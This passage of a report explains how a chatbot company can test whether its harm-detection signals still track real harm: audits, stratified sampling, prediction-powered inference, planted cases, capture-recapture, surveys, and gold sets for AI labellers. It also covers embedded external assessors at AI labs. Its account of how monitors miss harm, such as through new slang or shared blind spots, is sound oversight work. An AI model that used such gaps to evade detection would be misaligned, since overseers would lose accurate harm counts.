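The NIST findings are a collection of expert opinions, so they can't show how common each obstacle is or which matters most. For example, workshop participants talked more about how people interact with AI, while the papers covered security more. That could mean researchers have neglected how people interact with AI, or just that different people came to the workshops.

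### Assessors inside AI companies

Some AI companies have begun giving outsiders much closer access than any of these laws clearly requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

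OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These terms are a clear improvement on those for METR's earlier review of Anthropic's risk report, which Anthropic could have vetoed. Assessors who can look through transcripts and talk to engineers should also learn more about a company's monitoring, including things no one there thought to put in a report.

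Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator and have legal powers, these assessors depend on a company's agreement. What they can find at OpenAI also depends heavily on the agreed scope. An assessor asked to test a new model for deception may never see how the company counts misuse, and so could not discover that the count had stopped tracking it.

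## Ways to test whether a signal still tracks harm

The chatbot company from the earlier example had 1,000 harmful conversations out of a million in a good week and 2,000 in a bad week. Its detector caught 800 harmful conversations each week, so the flag count stayed at about 1,800. A useful test has to distinguish those two weeks. The statistics for this are mostly old and well understood, but harm is rare, so most tests need a lot of labels.

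### Random audits of all traffic

The most direct test is to draw conversations at random, flagged or not, and have people label them. If *p* is the prevalence and the company wants a 95% interval of plus or minus a fraction *r* of the estimate, it needs

*n* = (1.96 / *r*)² · (1 − *p*) / *p*

Estimating a prevalence of 0.1% to within ±20% requires 96 × 999, or about 96,000, labeled conversations. Only about 96 of them will be harmful, and the precision depends almost entirely on that number. At a minute per conversation, the audit takes 1,600 hours, or a week's work for 40 people. A company that only wants to notice a doubling could accept ±40% and label about 24,000 conversations.

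Smaller audits often find nothing. If *n* conversations contain no harm, the 95% upper limit on prevalence is about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies use this "rule of 3" for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. An audit that finds no harm in 3,000 conversations is still compatible with a prevalence of 0.1%, or 1,000 harmful conversations out of a million each week.

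AI labellers make large audits affordable. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in each of three policy areas that Dobi and colleagues describe, and can typically detect a weekly change of 5 to 6.5%. But the researchers report that day-to-day swings often come more from labelling decisions and changes in topic than from sampling error, and labelling more items doesn't reduce those swings. When an alert fires, Pinterest therefore relabels the same sample and sends experts the posts that most influenced the estimate before it accepts the change as real.

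Even a perfect random audit covers only what is in the logs, and only harm that a reviewer can recognise by reading.

### Auditing what the detector did not flag

If reviewers already read every flagged conversation, the company can audit only the unflagged ones. In the earlier example, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations should contain about 2 missed harms in the good week and 12 in the bad one.

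These counts vary by chance, so the company needs a threshold. If it investigates whenever an audit finds six or more, it will have a false alarm in about 1.7% of good weeks, or roughly once a year, and will catch a week as bad as the example 98% of the time. A milder decline is harder to spot. If the detector missed 400 conversations a week instead of 200, the expected count would be 4, and the audit would reach the threshold only about one week in five. Adding up the counts from several weeks makes a decline like this easier to detect.

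Twelve missed harms in a 1% sample imply about 1,200 missed overall. Adding the 800 that the detector caught gives 2,000 harmful conversations and a sensitivity of 40%. The 95% range for the sensitivity runs from about 28% to 56%, well below the old 80%. This method needs about a tenth as many labels as the full random audit.

The audit's main drawback is that it reduces users' privacy. It will also miss any new kind of harm that both the reviewers and the detector fail to recognise.

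### Spending labels where harm is likely

A detector usually gives each conversation a score and flags those above a threshold. Conversations just below the threshold are more likely to be harmful than those with very low scores, so it makes sense to read more of them. In stratified sampling, the company divides the traffic into groups, or strata, samples each separately, and scales each result up to the size of its group.

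Suppose 150 of the 200 missed harms in the good week are among the 10,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. Reviewers read 2,000 of those 10,000 conversations and 8,000 of the other 988,000. The standard error of the estimated number of missed harms is then about 82, compared with 141 for a plain sample of 10,000. A plain sample would need about 30,000 labels to get the same standard error.

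This works only for harm that the detector nearly caught. If 1,000 extra harmful conversations appear in the bad week and all have very low scores, the stratified sample has a slightly higher standard error than the plain one (361 compared with 346).

The arithmetic can also mislead when a group contains very little harm. In the good week, reviewers would find an average of 0.4 harmful conversations among the 8,000 with low scores, so about two-thirds of the time they would find none. The usual formula then counts the whole group as harmless, which makes the interval too low and too narrow. By the rule of three, the group could still contain up to about 370 missed harms. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which tests a method that uses predictions to guide labelling, reports severe problems with intervals missing the true value on a dataset of rare events.

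Pinterest uses a related method, importance sampling, which samples risky-looking posts more often and then corrects for this with weights. This made violations 6 to 11 times as common in its samples. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, moderate use of the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%, but very heavy use made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate use did, because the occasional violation with a low score got an enormous weight.

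*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines stratified sampling with importance sampling and tests the combination on six datasets. On one set of handwritten digits, where the classifier got about 1% wrong, stratifying alone gave no gain over random sampling, while the combination was about nine times as efficient with 100 labels. On another set of digits, importance sampling alone did better than the combination. A company should probably test the options on its own past data before choosing.

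### Prediction-powered inference

The company can also use the detector's output for all million conversations and have people measure only its errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

(average prediction for all traffic) + (average of the true label minus the prediction in a random labelled sample)

In the bad week, the detector flags 0.18% of all conversations. A random sample of 100,000 should contain about 200 harmful conversations and 180 flagged ones. The correction is the difference, 20 in 100,000 or 0.02%, and adding it to 0.18% gives the correct rate of 0.2%. This calculation doesn't assume a value for sensitivity or specificity, so an outdated value can't distort the result.

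*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of labels needed falls by a fraction of about *R*², the squared correlation between predictions and true labels. For the detector in the good week, *R*² is 0.36, so the audit needs about 62,000 labels instead of 96,000. In the bad week, *R*² is only 0.18. The method therefore saves the fewest labels when the detector has deteriorated, although the estimate remains correct.

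These savings require a change to the original method, which gives the detector's predictions full weight. In the good week, the detector is wrong about 1,199 conversations (999 false alarms and 200 misses), more than the 1,000 that are harmful, so the original method would take about 20% more labels than ignoring the detector. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the predictions less weight when they are poor, in this case about 44% of full weight.

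### Planting known cases

The company can insert conversations it knows are harmful, instead of searching for harm, and count how many the detector flags. This measures sensitivity directly and with little work. With 400 planted cases and a sensitivity of 80%, the 95% interval is about ±4 percentage points.

Airports have tested screeners with simulated threats for decades. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that US checkpoints would soon use "threat image projection". In this system, a computer adds a picture of a gun or other threat to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it.

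In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared about 1.2 million projections at a European airport with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on projected images also did better in the covert tests, so the projections are useful for comparing screeners. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones.

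Some of the projected images make the threat too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged that 34% had visible artefacts or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images in which the computer had added the threat to loose items in a tray.

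The hit rate on projected images also rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures, and the data can't separate the two. The airport's test of its screeners could therefore also have started to track their skill less closely.

Planted conversations have the same weakness, because staff tend to write the kinds of messages that the engineers had in mind when they built the detector. If users then switch to new slang, the detector may still catch 80% of the planted cases but only 40% of the real ones. Adding disguised versions of real conversations, including some that the detector missed, makes the test more realistic. The company can also copy the airports' covert tests by having testers use ordinary accounts in every app that offers the chatbot. This tests both whether the conversation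 reaches the logs and whether the detector flags it. Staff need a way to remove planted cases from the statistics and to prevent moderators from sending an ambulance to a fictional user.

### Two detectors and their overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and checking how many of the next catch have marks. The same method, capture–recapture, works with two detectors. In the bad week, suppose detector A finds 800 harmful conversations, an unrelated detector B finds 300, and 120 are on both lists. A found 120 of B's 300, or 40%. If A also found 40% of all the others, the total is

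800 × 300 / 120 = 2,000

This test takes little extra work if the company already has two detectors, although people must first remove the false alarms from both detectors' lists. Chance alone gives a 95% range of about 1,740 to 2,240.

That range assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to find a harmful conversation that A found than one that A missed. This is rarely true. Suppose half of the 2,000 harmful conversations are blatant and half are subtle. A finds 700 of the blatant ones and 100 of the subtle ones, and B finds 270 and 30. Even if neither detector influences the other, both will find about 192 of the same conversations, because both do better on blatant ones. The estimate is then 800 × 300 / 192 = 1,250, which is far too low. If they had 240 in common, the estimate would be 1,000, and the company would conclude that nothing had changed since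 the good week.

If engineers built B to catch what A misses, the two will overlap less and the estimate will be too high. An overlap of 60 would give an estimate of 4,000.

*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which covers Norwegian records of deaths at work, explains that two lists alone aren't enough to tell whether the lists are dependent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, which lets analysts model some of the dependence. Dependence can matter a lot, since *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* found that all of its sources of whooping-cough cases were dependent. Two AI detectors are probably a poor choice as well, because *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that language models' labels for harmful election posts agreed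 with one another more than human labellers' did, so the models may share mistakes.

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) makes such an estimate for a set of 2,000 prediction markets. A keyword search flagged 49 of them and a semantic classifier flagged 56, with 30 in common, which implies a total of about 91. The paper uses this figure to diagnose how much the two methods miss but doesn't rely on it as a count, because both probably find the same obvious cases.

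Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) offer a better solution in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*. They make the second source a random sample, which is independent of the first source by design, however biased the first source is. To estimate how many breast cancers had come back among patients in the Atlanta area, they combined hospitals' reports with a review of 200 randomly chosen patients' records. For the chatbot, if a 1% random sample turns up 12 harms the detector missed, the estimated total is 800 + 12 / 0.01 = 2,000, the same calculation as in the audit of unflagged traffic.

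### Surveys, holdout groups and outside records

The methods so far depend on someone recognising harm in a conversation, but users can also report harm that isn't visible there. In Instagram's 2021 survey, for instance, users reported unwanted sexual advances in direct messages.

Surveys need large samples to detect small changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% of users to 11%, a company needs about 16,000 respondents in each of two rounds. It also has to ask the same questions in both rounds. People who have had a bad experience may be more or less likely to answer than other users, and users can't report harm they don't recognise, such as flattery they enjoy.

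Holdout groups can reveal slow effects and separate the effect of a product change from that of other events. For example, Facebook's test of ranking without some of its quality terms found a drop in activity that a one-month experiment would have missed. For rare harms, the groups must be huge. If one user in 1,000 suffers a harm each month and a new safeguard prevents a fifth of those cases, detecting the difference in a month takes about 350,000 people per group. The company also has to leave one group without the safeguard, which is hard to defend once there is good reason to think it works. And if the change affects what other people post, its effects will reach the holdout group too.

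Outside records can show what happened to people after they closed the app, as the CDC's figures revealed the errors of Google Flu Trends. A chatbot company could ask poison centres for cases in which the patient mentioned a chatbot and, with the patients' consent, check whether its detector had flagged the conversations. If it had flagged 6 out of 40, its estimated sensitivity for such cases would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 30%. This estimate is imprecise, but it would rule out a sensitivity of 80%.

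Records like these usually arrive late and over-represent severe cases. They also depend on someone connecting the harm to its cause, which the man with bromide poisoning did not do when he arrived at the hospital.

### Running the old and new methods side by side

When a company changes a definition, a detector or a labeller, it should apply both the old and new versions to the same sample for a while. Suppose the old rules mark 60 violations in 100,000 views and the new rules mark 90, with 55 in common. Only the 40 views marked by one set of rules but not the other affect the comparison. The new rules find 30 more violations, with a 95% range of about 18 to 42. With a different sample for each set of rules, the range would be twice as wide, from about 6 to 54.

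If Meta had published such a comparison when it retrained its reviewers in 2025, outsiders could have seen how much of the increase in violent content was real. The comparison requires a second set of labels during the overlap. Similarly, when Pinterest updates the risk scores that guide its sampling, it calculates prevalence with the old and new scores and confirms that the results agree within statistical error. It also records which version of the policy, prompt and model produced each label, and periodically relabels old samples.

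A conversion factor from one overlap may not last. If the new rules find 1.5 times as many violations as the old ones today, that ratio will change when the mix of violations does, so the comparison is worth repeating after a few months. The comparison also requires access to the old method. Perspective, a Google service that many researchers have used to measure toxic comments, closes at the end of 2026. Anyone who wants to compare it with a replacement has to label a sample with both before then.

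### Checking AI labellers

If a language model labels the audits, the company needs to check the model too. The usual tool is a gold set, a fixed collection of examples labelled by human experts. The model labels the set again at regular intervals and after every update. Since the examples stay the same, a change in the results must come from the model.

Recent evidence suggests that labellers' errors vary enormously:

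- In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the language model Mistral labelled 60% of non-hateful tweets as hate speech, while another, Zephyr, failed to label 73% of offensive posts as offensive.
- *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) found that 19 of an AI judge's 51 positive verdicts were wrong, although it had missed no positive cases.
- In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), an AI judge disagreed with the human labels on 13.6% of examples, which was about as good as the best specialised hate-speech detectors.

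If a company replaced one of these labellers with another, its count could rise or fall severalfold overnight.

For rare harms, the gold set needs very many harmless examples. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a case in which about 200 human labels produce an interval ten percentage points wide, which is adequate for a common outcome but far too wide for a harm with a prevalence of 0.1%. Dobi and colleagues suggest correcting the estimate once the labeller's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. At 0.1% prevalence, that threshold is 0.01%, and by the rule of three, the labeller would have to classify 30,000 harmless examples without an error to show that its rate was lower. It is more practical to have people check every conversation in the audit that the AI marks as harmful, plus a random sample of the others.

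A good overall score can also hide errors that create a false trend. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared AI labels with crowd workers' labels on 1.25 million news comments. Among non-toxic comments, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled as toxic 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more uses of "you" or similar words. A single human rater labelled 6% and 10% as toxic, respectively.

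In Haiku's labels, toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, while in the crowd's labels it fell slightly. People say "you" more often deep in a thread, where they are answering each other, and two-thirds of the false rise disappeared when Yue rewrote "you" in the third person. A platform using this labeller could report growing toxicity just because its users had started talking to each other more.

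Overall agreement with humans did not reveal the problem. In one comparison, a version of Haiku that rated comments from 0 to 100 agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma did, but only Gemma got the direction of the trend right. A gold set should therefore be large enough to compare error rates between groups, such as long and short conversations or different languages. In Yue's simulated audits, a thousand well-chosen human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's trend.

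The human labels contain errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if people's labels are wrong, an AI judge's measured sensitivity reflects how often it agrees with those people, not how often it is right. Having several experts label each example reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

A fixed set also goes out of date as slang and tactics change, and its examples may leak into a model's training data. Pinterest refreshes its gold sets periodically and also has people check a random part of each day's sample. Keeping part of the set fixed shows whether the labeller has changed, and adding new examples shows whether the labeller can still handle current content.

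### A schedule for one harm

Suppose the chatbot company wants to monitor replies that encourage people to harm themselves or fail to discourage it. Its signal is the weekly flag count, and its traffic and detector are those of the good week. It could adopt a schedule like this:

| When | Test | Result that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | People read all flagged conversations and 10,000 random unflagged ones | Six or more missed harms: investigate |
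| Every week | 100 planted conversations, some through other companies' apps | Fewer than 70 flagged: check the detector and the logs |
| Every four weeks | Estimate sensitivity from the combined audits | Below two-thirds: retire the signal |
| Every quarter | Survey users, and replace some of the planted cases | More reported harm while flags are flat: look for harm the definition leaves out |
| At every change of detector, definition or labeller | Run the old and new versions on the same sample | A clear difference: start a new series |
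| Every year | Compare with cases from hospitals and crisis lines | Fewer than half left any trace in the logs: retire the signal |

Reviewers would read about 11,900 conversations a week. At a minute each, that would take roughly 200 hours, or five full-time reviewers. An AI labeller could do most of the reading, but then the company would also need the gold set.

The four-week rule uses sensitivity rather than the number of missed harms, because that number can rise when harm becomes more common. In four good weeks, the detector catches 3,200 harmful conversations and the audits should find about 8 that it missed. Estimated sensitivity falls below two-thirds only if the audits find 17 or more. The probability of that happening by chance is about 0.4%, so the company would retire a working signal about one year in twenty. In four weeks like the bad one, the audits should find about 48, and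 the rule would almost certainly catch the problem.

When the company retires the signal, it stops using the flag count as evidence about harm and instead reports the audit's estimate until a new detector has passed the same tests for four weeks. Engineers can still use the count to plan the reviewers' workload. The company could also recalibrate the count using the new sensitivity, but that would be safe only while the audits continued, and the audits already provide an estimate.

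The company should write down the two-thirds threshold before the first audit, because after a bad result people can easily find a reason why that month was unusual. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the flag count should make the decision.
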